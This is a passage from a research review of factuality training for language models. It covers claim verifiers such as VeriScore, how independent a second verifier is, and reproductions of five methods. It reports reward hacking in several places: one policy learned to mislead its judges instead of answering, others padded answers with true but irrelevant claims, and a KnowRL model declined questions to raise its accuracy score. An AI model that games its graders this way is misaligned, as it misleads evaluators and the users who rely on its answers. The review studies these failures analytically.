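The apparent success was false, because the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the smaller reasoning judge had learned to mislead judges instead of answering the request. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples of its output and found this in all of them. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against the tactic did not help. The tactic also worked on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, which uses different prompts and a different judge. That judge, GPT-4.1, rated the policy's output above the baseline model's about 90% of the time. Comparing the training judge's score with either outside judge's would have suggested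 little or no inflation.

Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this. After training with the bonus for self-praise, their policy's score on a test of precise instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. A claim verifier is less vulnerable to such tactics because it checks separate statements against retrieved text. It isn't immune, since a language model still reads the policy's text to extract the claims.

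A second judge that applies every criterion correctly can still miss a decline in quality if the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel of three models to compare the strong-judge medical policy with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

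The rubrics help explain the conflict. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including specified content, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training.

The fall in factual correctness is hard to interpret because the judges were told to base that rating on the number of false claims, not their share. An answer that triples in length at constant precision has three times as many errors and gets a lower rating. Within individual prompts, answers that met more of the content criteria tended to have more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20) but not a higher error rate (−0.01). Factual precision might therefore have shown little change, even though a reader would have encountered more errors.

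Claim verifiers penalize false statements, so this imbalance affects them less, but they also fail to detect a decline in relevance or concision. The rubric-free judges also had instructions to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes, which may have enlarged the untrained model's lead.

### A larger gain under an outside judge

One study suggests the opposite. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, optimised their model's instructions without changing its weights. The model, GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Smaller OpenAI models checked whether each cited page was relevant and supported the claim. Another language model read their feedback, proposed new instructions, and kept those that scored well.

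Claude Opus 4.8 regraded 12 test tasks and measured a rise in reward of 0.129 on a scale from 0 to 1. The OpenAI judges used in training had measured a rise of only 0.069 on the same tasks, so on these figures they understated the gain.

The result shows no sign of inflation, but with only 12 tasks it can't rule out a moderate amount. On the full test set of 500, the change in reward varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a 12-task average has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2.

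Even so, there are reasons to expect less inflation here. One author labeled a sample of citations by hand, and the OpenAI judge of factual support disagreed with 9 of the labels. The judge was too lenient in 7 of those cases, but the search had little chance to exploit this because it ran the agent only 240 times and produced six new sets of instructions.

The gain measured during the search was still inflated, but for a different reason. Under the same judges, the reward rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the best instructions but by only 0.079 on the 500 test tasks. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to picking a winner from a few noisy scores. The chosen instructions also included answers copied from the training questions, but these brought no measurable benefit, even on the questions they came from. Comparing the OpenAI judges' gain on the 24 selection tasks with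 Claude's gain on new tasks could have made this selection effect look like exploitation of the judge.

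## When is a second verifier independent of the first?

An outside verifier can expose only mistakes that it does not make itself. Two claim verifiers can share several parts, and replacing the language model in one of them changes only some of those parts.

### The parts that two verifiers can share

In the biography of Halla Brenning, the verifier accepted a false birthplace because it had found a page about her student years in Bergen. Whether a second verifier would repeat the mistake depends on what it has in common with the first.

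The most obvious part that two verifiers can share is the language model that gives the verdict. A more careful model might detect that the page never mentions a birth, but a model closely related to the original may misread the page in the same way.

The claim extractor decides which statements the verifier checks. If it keeps the place and year of birth together, as VeriScore's probably would, the false birthplace fails along with the false year. Other extractors split text much further. From a passage about a museum called Longwood House, SAFE produced four overlapping claims, one of which was "Longwood House is a place". A policy can easily earn reward from a list like that. Song and colleagues asked three annotators to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and the annotators picked VeriScore's over SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments.

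Independence also depends on the evidence source. VeriScore's verdict model reads only the title, link and snippet (a short extract from the page) of each search result. Without the rest of the page, a snippet that mentions Brenning and Bergen together could mislead almost any model. Two verifiers that send the same claim to the same search engine will mostly get the same snippets. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the choice of evidence source changed the scores more than any training method did.

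Verifiers also need a rule for what counts as supported. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The evidence fully supported 55% of the claims, at least partly contradicted 5%, and was incomplete for the other 40%. VeriScore counts incomplete evidence as a failure, so applying its rule perfectly gives a precision of 55%. A verifier that rejected only claims with contradicting evidence would give 95%. Two verifiers that use VeriScore's rule will both reject the claim about Brenning's medal, which is real but hard to find online.

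Finally, both verifiers can ignore relevance. If a biography of Brenning adds that Bergen is a port, FActScore and VeriScore both count that as another supported claim. SAFE has a relevance check, but Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore because it was slow and costly and removed verifiable claims.

### Four classes of overlap

These five parts give four classes of overlap between a training verifier and an evaluation verifier.

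| Class | What the two verifiers share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | everything | training and testing with the same version of FActScore |
| Same method, different models | everything except the language models | training with VeriScore on one model and testing with VeriScore on another |
| Different method, shared parts | at least one part, but not the whole procedure | training with FActScore and testing with VeriScore, which both ignore relevance |
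| Different in all parts | none of the five parts | training with VeriScore and testing on short questions with an answer key, graded by an unrelated model |

An answer key belongs in the last class because people chose the correct answers in advance, and an answer has to address the question to match the key. But it tests short answers, so it can't replace a check of long ones.

The classes describe where two verifiers could share errors, not how many they share. "Different method, shared parts" is especially broad. It includes pairs that share only a language model and pairs that share only a search engine. These two kinds of pair will miss different errors, so it helps to name the shared part as well as the class.

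Human checks can also share a source with a verifier. The annotators who rechecked biographies for Tian and colleagues relied on Wikipedia, as FActScore does. If an article contained a false claim, both would have accepted it.

### VeriScore graded by VeriScore

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues is a borderline case. They trained with their fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original, so the two verifiers use different language models but follow the same method.

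| Part | Training verifier | Evaluation verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model that extracts claims | Llama-3.3-70B | a fine-tuned Mistral model |
| Model that gives verdicts | Llama-3.3-70B | a fine-tuned Llama 3 model |
| Definition of a claim | VeriScore's | VeriScore's |
| Evidence | Google Search | Google Search |
| Rule for support | VeriScore's | VeriScore's |
| Relevance of claims | ignored | ignored |

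Both verdict models come from the Llama family, as does the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, so even the models are only partly different. Fine-tuning does separate them somewhat, since Song and colleagues trained the original VeriScore's models on claims extracted by GPT-4 and verdicts from GPT-4o.

Under the evaluation verifier, the policy's average precision over six sets of prompts rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Precision rose on every set, by 19.4 to 32.6 points. The number of supported claims per answer also rose, from 23.5 to 29.0, so the policy did not gain precision just by writing less.

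Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore partly "to validate the generalization of our VeriScore implementation", but it is only a partial test. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit the way Llama-3.3-70B reads search results, scoring with two other models would probably have shown an improvement much smaller than 23 points. But it would not have detected a habit of making claims that misleading snippets appear to support, because the snippets came from the same search engine.

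In the earlier worked example, the false acceptance rate rose from 0.20 to 0.40, and the training verifier reported a gain of 16.2 points when the true gain was 10. Suppose half of that rise came from misleading snippets and half from misreadings by the training verifier's model. For a second verifier that used other models but the same snippets, the rate would rise only to 0.30, and the reported gain would be 12.2 points. Comparing the two verifiers would reveal 4.0 points of inflation but miss the other 2.2.

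Nobody can do this calculation for the real policy, because the paper reports only the evaluation verifier's scores. The evaluation verifier may also have influenced the choice of main policy, because Chen and colleagues compared several reward settings on the same six sets of prompts. If so, it was not strictly held out. The effect is probably small, since the two settings they recommend differ by only 1 point of precision.

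### True claims that miss the question

The same comparison of reward settings shows a problem that changing models could not reveal. Chen and colleagues trained policies with different combinations of the three reward terms for precision, detail and relevance, then asked GPT-4o to compare each policy's answers with the untrained model's. The table shows averages over the six prompt sets, with claims counted per answer.

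| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

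The policy rewarded for precision and detail had the best precision and the worst win rate. Its precision was 4.8 points higher than that of the policy rewarded for precision alone, which is surprising because longer answers give a model more chances to be wrong. It made 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones, so supported claims made up about 95% of the net increase. By comparison, VeriScore had accepted only about half of the untrained model's claims.

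Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the policy had made these safe claims by adding general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a policy who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

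A second accurate verifier would also accept these facts, as it would those from the VeriScore policy that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained. The share of true claims may have risen, so this isn't inflation, but the verifier's score no longer tracks whether the answer is useful to the person who asked.

Amatya and colleagues trained their own FactGRPO policy for about a tenth as long as the original and found irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies it generated. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that writes long answers.

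The main model's win rate also deserves some caution. During training, the untrained model wrote its own answer and judged whether the policy's was better. In the evaluation, GPT-4o made much the same comparison with a different prompt. The rise in win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% that came with the relevance reward therefore depends on two related judges, much as the precision gain does. The low win rate of 36.9% does not have this problem, because that policy was trained without the relevance reward.

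### Do related models make the same mistakes?

Changing the language model helps only if the new model makes different mistakes. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favor models trained on answers from related models. Three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned small "student" models on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers compare the students' answers.

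The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. For each student, let *w* be its win rate under its own teacher and *a* the average of its win rates under the two teachers. The score is (*w* − *a*)/*a*, averaged over the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%.

For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, so a student won roughly 1.6 times as often when its own teacher was the judge. The score was lower when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers.

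| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |

The table covers only one pair of students, which learned by copying their teachers' answers, and it gives no confidence intervals. Factuality training is closer to another experiment, in which the teachers only chose the better of two answers and the students learned from those choices by DPO. The score in that experiment was 5.2%. Li and colleagues did not test online reinforcement learning.

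Much of the bias came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A claim extractor also discards most of an answer's style, so this bias probably affects claim verifiers less.

Pairing GPT-4o with Llama gave leakage scores near zero for both types of student. The leakage score only detects differences between judges, so this could mean either that neither judge was biased or that both wrongly favored the same features.

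Unrelated models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. A claim verifier does a similar task in its last stage.

The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges it is

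effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)·φ)

which gives 2.2 for the nine models. Two judges from different families are worth 1.44 independent votes, and two from the same family, with a φ of about 0.44, are worth 1.39. By this measure, choosing a second judge from another company gains very little. The most strongly correlated pair of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

The correlation also shows how often a second model repeats the first one's mistakes. The models were wrong on about 32% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, a second model would also be wrong on 32% of the pairs the first got wrong. With a φ of 0.39, it is wrong on 59% of them.

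People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. The prompt contained both sentences, so the models had no retrieved evidence to disagree about. The result therefore applies most directly to two claim verifiers that use the same search results.

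### What a different model can catch

A model from another family can still differ in useful ways. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models from Qwen, Llama and OLMo on the same preferences. It then used the Qwen and Llama reward models, which were equally accurate on held-out pairs, to train policies from both families. Neither reward model could check facts, but they rewarded different ways of hiding ignorance.

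The researchers asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama reward model did so in only 17% to 30%, but they often avoided ordinary factual questions too, for example by explaining how to look up the answer. The Llama reward model did not score the untrained Qwen policy's answers higher when they contained invented details, so comparing the two reward models could have exposed the Qwen reward model's weakness.

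It would not have exposed a weakness that both had. When a user suggested a wrong answer, neither reward model consistently scored a response lower for agreeing, although the more accurate "gold" reward models did. The language model did not become more likely to agree during training, apparently because neither reward model scored agreement higher.

Wang, Du and colleagues also asked whether a policy can more easily exploit a reward model from its own family. This question is about a policy and its verifier rather than two verifiers, but it bears on Chen and colleagues' all-Llama experiment. Reward models scored outputs from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. But the share of the reward gain that did not appear in the gold models' scores was almost the same for related and unrelated pairs. The difference was 0.002 under reinforcement learning, with a 95% interval of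 about ±0.10.

A fixed advantage of this sort cancels out when comparing a policy before and after training, but it can distort comparisons between policies from different families. The amount of training data mattered much more. When the policy chose the best of 64 answers, the unconfirmed share was 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs and 17% for those trained on 80,000. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

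These results concern reward models and the policies they train. For errors shared between two reward models, Wang, Du and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving (2022) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found correlated errors in groups of reward models with common pretraining.

### A stronger judge or new evidence

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) compared stronger judges with a verifier that looks things up. It studied an agent that stores its past answers, grades them itself and reuses them later. The agent's weights never change, but an inflated grade makes it more likely to trust a wrong answer. In one test, the agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, marked 144 of 300 stored answers as correct, but only 15 of those 144 were correct.

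The researchers then had other verifiers regrade the answers. Let *U* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent's error is *b* = the agent's grade − *U*, and the verifier's error is *ν* = the verifier's score − *U*. A useful verifier's scores should correlate strongly with *U*, and its errors should correlate weakly with the agent's. The last column below shows the correlation between the stored grades and *U* after the researchers lowered the grades that each verifier doubted. Before any correction, it was 0.22.

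| Verifier | Scores and truth | Verifier's errors and agent's errors | Corrected grades and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Verifier with retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The larger judges came closer to the truth but still shared errors with an agent built on another company's model. Averaging the three judges did not help, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best possible weighting of their scores, calculated using the correct answers, reached a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth. The verifier with retrieved evidence did far better on both measures.

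Some algebra shows why shared errors limit a correction. Asadolahi and colleagues split the verifier's error into a part that repeats the agent's error and a part unrelated to it, *ν* = *β*·*b* + *η*. If one moves the agent's grades towards the verifier's scores by the best possible amount, the share of the variance in *b* that disappears is

(1 − *β*)²·Var(*b*) / [(1 − *β*)²·Var(*b*) + Var(*η*)]

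Suppose Var(*η*) equals Var(*b*). A verifier that does not repeat the agent's errors (*β* = 0) removes half of the variance. One with *β* = 0.5 removes 20%, and one with *β* = 0.8 removes only 4%.

The error correlations of about 0.3 in the table may overstate how much the judges repeat the agent's mistakes. Both errors are calculated by subtracting the same *U*, which creates some positive correlation even between two graders whose scores are unrelated to each other and to the truth. This doesn't affect the judges' weak correlation with the truth or the small improvement in the corrected grades.

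Retrieval's advantage in this comparison also does not carry over directly to claim verifiers. The GPT judges had only their own knowledge, while the retrieval-based verifier had information that neither they nor the agent had used. VeriScore already retrieves evidence, so a second verifier that queries the same search engine would add another model's reading of the evidence but little new information. The study did not test such a pair. Its results suggest that changing the evidence source would reduce the correlation between the verifiers' errors more than changing the model would, though the difference is probably smaller than the table shows.

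New evidence can also come from a program's checks. In another experiment, the agent wrote database queries, and a program flagged stored queries that failed to run, returned nothing or contained a name missing from the question. About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong, compared with 46% of all stored queries. Lowering the flagged queries' grades raised the agent's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%, averaged over two runs. The checks miss many errors, but they do not depend on a language model's reading of the query. A program could similarly check birth dates and birthplaces in biographies against a structured database. This would catch the false claim about Bergen if the database had an entry for Brenning.

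## Do published gains survive a common evaluation?

Most published gains rest on one team's own training run and test. Amatya and colleagues repeated five factuality methods in their original setups, then trained all five on one base model and graded them with the same tests. None of the five reproduced in full, and no method clearly beat the base model on the common tests.

This result doesn't show that circular evaluation inflated the published gains, because a rerun usually produces a new model, which may have learned less than the original. The study contains some evidence about inflation, but most of it comes from outside the main comparison.

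### The five methods

Three of the methods train against a claim verifier. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) ranks answers by the share of their claims that a retrieval-based checker accepts, then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. FactAlign labels answers and individual sentences with a verifier modeled on SAFE, and FactGRPO uses VeriScore during online reinforcement learning.

The other two rely mainly on answer keys. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct short answers and gives wrong ones partial credit for sound reasoning, based on FActScore. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers per question to estimate whether the model knows the answer, then writes that estimate into the prompt and uses it to adjust the reward.

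### Repeating the original experiments

Amatya and colleagues retrained the 70-billion-parameter models and partly reproduced FLAME's factuality gain. FLAME scored 2.6 points higher on biographies than standard training, compared with 5.6 in the original paper. Its helpfulness win rate was 37.7%, compared with the published 51.2%, but the original reward models and judge were unavailable, and the substitutes may explain some of that gap.

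The verifier contributed little to FLAME's lead in either study. The DPO stage, which uses the verifier, lowered FActScore from 49.5% to 47.9% in the original study and from 54.6% to 54.2% in the rerun. FLAME led because its supervised stage gave it a higher starting score and because standard DPO lowered the score by more.

FactAlign provides better evidence on circularity because others could grade its released model. On 190 prompts, that model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the Llama-3-8B model it started from (95% interval 1.3 to 4.2). Precision rose 5.5 points, from 67.5% to 73.0%, close to the 6.6-point rise that *FactAlign* reports.

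Those scores relied on web search, whereas FactAlign's training labels came from a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia. When Amatya and colleagues graded with a rebuilt copy of that Wikipedia snapshot, the F1 gain was 3.1 points. A model that had learned to exploit gaps in the Wikipedia evidence should have gained much more with Wikipedia grading than with web search. The two gains differ by less than half a point, which is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between two scorings of one model on 64 prompts. But both gradings followed the SAFE procedure, so the comparison can't reveal errors in how SAFE splits text into claims or decides what counts as support.

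When Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign from scratch on Gemma-2B, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, whereas the FactAlign paper reports a rise of 24.8. They left out the general-purpose preference data that the original mixes in. The FactAlign paper's own run without those data also did not improve, so the missing data probably explain much of the difference. Most of the published rise came from longer answers, with the number of claims going from 67 to 135 while precision rose by only 2.2 points.

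FAITH's reinforcement learning stage raised precision by an average of 0.3 points over four question sets, compared with the 1.2 originally reported. Even in the published results, reinforcement learning contributed little. Dong and colleagues report that FAITH beat ordinary supervised training by 12.8 points on three of those sets, but it already led by 10.8 points before reinforcement learning.

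### A score that rises as correct answers fall

KnowRL's best-known result reproduced well as a percentage, but the underlying counts give a different impression. Ren and colleagues report that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56% after training. Amatya and colleagues graded the released model on 500 of the questions and found a rise from 2.00% to 5.71%.

| | Before training | After training |
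|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 51 | 465 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Correct ÷ attempted | 2.00% | 5.71% |

The published score counts only the questions that the model attempts. It more than doubled, even though correct answers fell from nine to two, because attempts fell from 449 to 35. One more correct answer would have raised the final score by almost 3 points.

GPT-4o-mini judged correctness in both training and the published test. But a flawless grader would have produced the same rise, because the rise comes from the denominator, not from grading mistakes. The score would still go up if *s* and *f* in the error-rate formula stayed fixed.

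The reward explains why the model declines to answer. With +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal, a model that is right with probability *p* earns 3*p* − 1 on average by answering. This is less than the reward for declining whenever *p* is below two-thirds, so a model that is right 2% of the time earns much more by declining. Declining is arguably also more honest, since wrong answers fell by more than 90%, but it is misleading to describe the result as higher accuracy.

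Fuller results from Ren and colleagues, averaged over five runs, show a milder form of the same pattern. After training, the same model's refusals on SimpleQA rose from 34.3% to 48.9%, and its wrong answers fell from 62.5% to 48.3%. The share of questions it answered correctly therefore fell from 3.2% to 2.8%, even though its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 4.9% to 5.5%.

### One base model and one set of tests

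For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues used every method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model. VeriScore graded long answers to 495 biography prompts and to a set of 253 fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and to the 817 TruthfulQA questions, which cover common misconceptions.

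The tests compared each trained model with the untrained one on the same prompts. For short answers, McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For long answers, the researchers resampled the prompts 10,000 times to see how much the difference varied. They also applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes many comparisons.

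The table gives the results for long answers. "Relevant" precision counts a supported claim only if a language model also judged it relevant to the prompt. Asterisks mark significant differences from the untrained model.

| Method | Claims per biography | Biography precision | Relevant | Alpaca-Fact precision | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
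| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1%* | 23.7%* | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2%* | 10.1%* | 9.7%* |

Only two improvements were significant. One is FAITH's relevant precision on biographies, which is an artifact of very short answers. FAITH's supervised training uses short answers from question sets as targets, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. On Alpaca-Fact, this brevity produced very low precision because most answers contained no claims and the researchers counted those as zero. If those answers were excluded, FAITH's precision would be 78.1%.

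The other is FactGRPO's F1 on biographies after the relevance filter, which rose from 32.5% to 34.2%. Even this gain depends on *K*, which the researchers had fixed at 20. At 23, the gain was no longer significant.

None of the methods improved significantly on short answers. FactGRPO's correct answers on SimpleQA rose from 34 to 52, but its wrong answers rose from 154 to 534 because it declined far fewer questions. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, and FAITH's fell to 17.0%. The other three methods stayed within 2 points of the untrained model.

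Low statistical power can't explain the missing gains. The long-form tests detected a 1.7-point difference in F1, so they would easily have detected the roughly 20-point rise in precision that Chen and colleagues published for FactGRPO.

### Was there enough training to cause inflation?

FactGRPO should have had an advantage on the benchmark, since VeriScore computed both its training reward and the long-form scores. But Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, about 11% of the original run, and used adapters instead of updating all the weights as the original did.

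The reward barely moved during this run. Averaged over successive blocks of 80 steps, it was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718. It would have risen if the policy had learned to exploit VeriScore's errors or had become more truthful. Neither happened to any visible extent, so the flat test scores cannot be used to estimate how much of a fully trained policy's gain would be inflation. The researchers had predicted a gain far below the published one, and they describe the run as a test of a tenth of the training budget, not of the method.

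But short reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation. In the original experiment, supervised training alone raised precision by about 10 points on both biographies and Alpaca-Fact. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 supervised examples, but precision barely changed, going from 35.1% to 35.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 61.6% on Alpaca-Fact.

Adapters may have learned less from those examples than full fine-tuning would. The finished FactGRPO model shows signs of this. It is supposed to reason inside marked tags before it answers, but it did so in 83% of biographies, 60% of Alpaca-Fact answers and only 6% of SimpleQA answers. The evaluation also differed, since the same untrained Llama model scored 25.9% on biographies in the original study and about 35% in this one. Nobody has separated these causes.

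A VeriScore reward can improve a similar model more. In *Only Say What You Know*, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 48.2% to 55.0% on biographies and from 71.6% to 75.6% on AlpacaFact. But the same reward slightly lowered the F1 of both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, averaged over the paper's five prompt sets.

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues also departed from the original FLAME method by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on answers reused from Llama-2-70B. FLAME is meant to avoid this. Lin and colleagues recommend that a model learn from its own answers to factual questions, because they found that a model hallucinates more when it learns from text containing facts it doesn't know. In their pilot study, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.9% on biographies after training on its own answers, but only 35.7% after training on answers written with the help of retrieved documents,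 even though those answers were much more accurate.

KnowRL and FAITH target short questions, and parts of their rewards stop working on long prompts. KnowRL, for instance, looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but an open-ended question has no title. Adapters don't explain either method's results, since the original papers also used adapters.

Each method also had only one training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with another random seed. FactGRPO was retrained with the full reward because its first run had omitted the relevance term, which provides a partial repeat. The verdicts for the two runs differed on about a fifth of the short questions, though neither run was significantly better overall, and their long-form scores differed by less than 2 points.

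### Scoring every method's answers with every reward

If training teaches a policy to satisfy one particular reward, that reward should score the policy's answers unusually high. Amatya and colleagues checked this by scoring each method's answers with all five rewards. The first row below gives the untrained model's score, and the other rows give differences from it. Bold marks a method scored with its own reward, and asterisks mark significant differences.

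| Answers by | FLAME reward | FactAlign reward | KnowRL reward | FactGRPO reward | FAITH reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.13 | −1.15 | −0.392 | −1.000 | 3.85 |
| FLAME | **−0.09*** | −0.25* | +0.050* | 0.000 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | **+0.05*** | +0.026 | 0.000 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12* | +0.03 | **+0.004** | 0.000 | −0.32 |
| FactGRPO | −0.40* | −2.24* | −0.349* | **+1.028*** | −3.97 |

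The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column make sense. The FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH rewards are per thousand words, so they depend on an answer's length as well as its quality. FAITH's own answers are missing because dividing by the length of a one-word answer gives meaningless values.

Two of the four methods scored significantly higher than the untrained model under their own reward. FactAlign's advantage is small. FactGRPO's advantage of +1.028 comes from the format check, which gives −1 to any answer without the reasoning tags, whatever its content. Every other model's answers failed that check, so the difference doesn't show whether FactGRPO had learned to make claims that VeriScore accepts.

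FLAME's answers scored lower than the untrained model's under FLAME's own reward, and KnowRL's answers scored about the same as the untrained model's under KnowRL's reward. Training had not raised the scores it was meant to optimize, so there was no gain to inflate. If the policies had learned to exploit their rewards, the bold entries would be unusually high. The table is therefore weak evidence about longer or more successful training runs, in which a policy has more opportunity to adapt to its verifier.

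Amatya and colleagues instead conclude from the table that the rewards favor length, format or brevity over factuality. The format check and FAITH's one-word answers support this. But the common benchmark showed few real differences in factuality between these models, so the rewards had few to detect.

### Supported claims that don't answer the prompt

The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for the models that write long answers. These drops are upper estimates, because human annotators later agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals, but with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim.

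FactGRPO's reward gives credit for irrelevant claims. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, a model from the first training run replied that it might have no information about such a person, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. The factual part of the reward was 0.84 out of 1. This run lacked the relevance term, but that term is worth at most 0.1, so it could not have outweighed the factual score.

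It is less clear that training taught the policy to write irrelevant supported claims. FactGRPO wrote them in 36% of its biographies, and other methods with long answers did so in up to 46%. On biographies, the filter lowered precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO lost more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. The reward can be exploited this way, but the policy's reward stayed flat, so it had not exploited it much.

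### Checking the biographies against Wikipedia

Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article to see how much the evidence source mattered. They kept the same claims and verdict model but replaced the web results with short passages from the article. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method with long answers. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%.

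The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while web search supported nearly every claim that the articles did. VeriScore may still have been right to accept some of the other three-fifths, because an article omits many true facts about its subject. The passages were also only 25 words long, so a claim could fail because its evidence was spread over two of them. Human annotators who checked the article-based verdicts confirmed 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections.

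The ranking of the methods changed too. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. KnowRL remained significantly below the untrained model. If FactGRPO had learned to make claims that web snippets only seem to support, those claims should have lost more support than others when the snippets were removed, and FactGRPO should have fallen relative to the untrained model rather than risen.

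This is limited evidence against inflation, because the policy had trained only briefly and the claim extractor and verdict model stayed the same, so any errors they made remained. It does show that a ranking based on one evidence source can be fragile when the methods' scores are this close.

### What the human audit says about false acceptance

Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They drew 50 claims from the untrained model and 50 from each method, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. A claim counted as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates and places.

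The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labeled. VeriScore matched them on 84% of the 203 claims where they agreed. They confirmed 97% of its acceptances and 65% of its rejections.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate, which is different from the 3% of acceptances that are wrong. An overall match of 84% implies that VeriScore accepted about 122 of the 203 claims and rejected about 81.

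| | Annotators: supported | Annotators: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepted | about 118 | about 4 |
| VeriScore rejected | about 28 | about 53 |

VeriScore therefore accepted about 4 of the 57 unsupported claims, so *f* is roughly 7%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 17%. It accepted about 118 of the 146 supported ones, so *s* is roughly 81%. If those rates stay fixed, a true gain of 20 points would appear as about 15, so VeriScore's tendency to reject supported claims could shrink a gain of the published size but not eliminate it.

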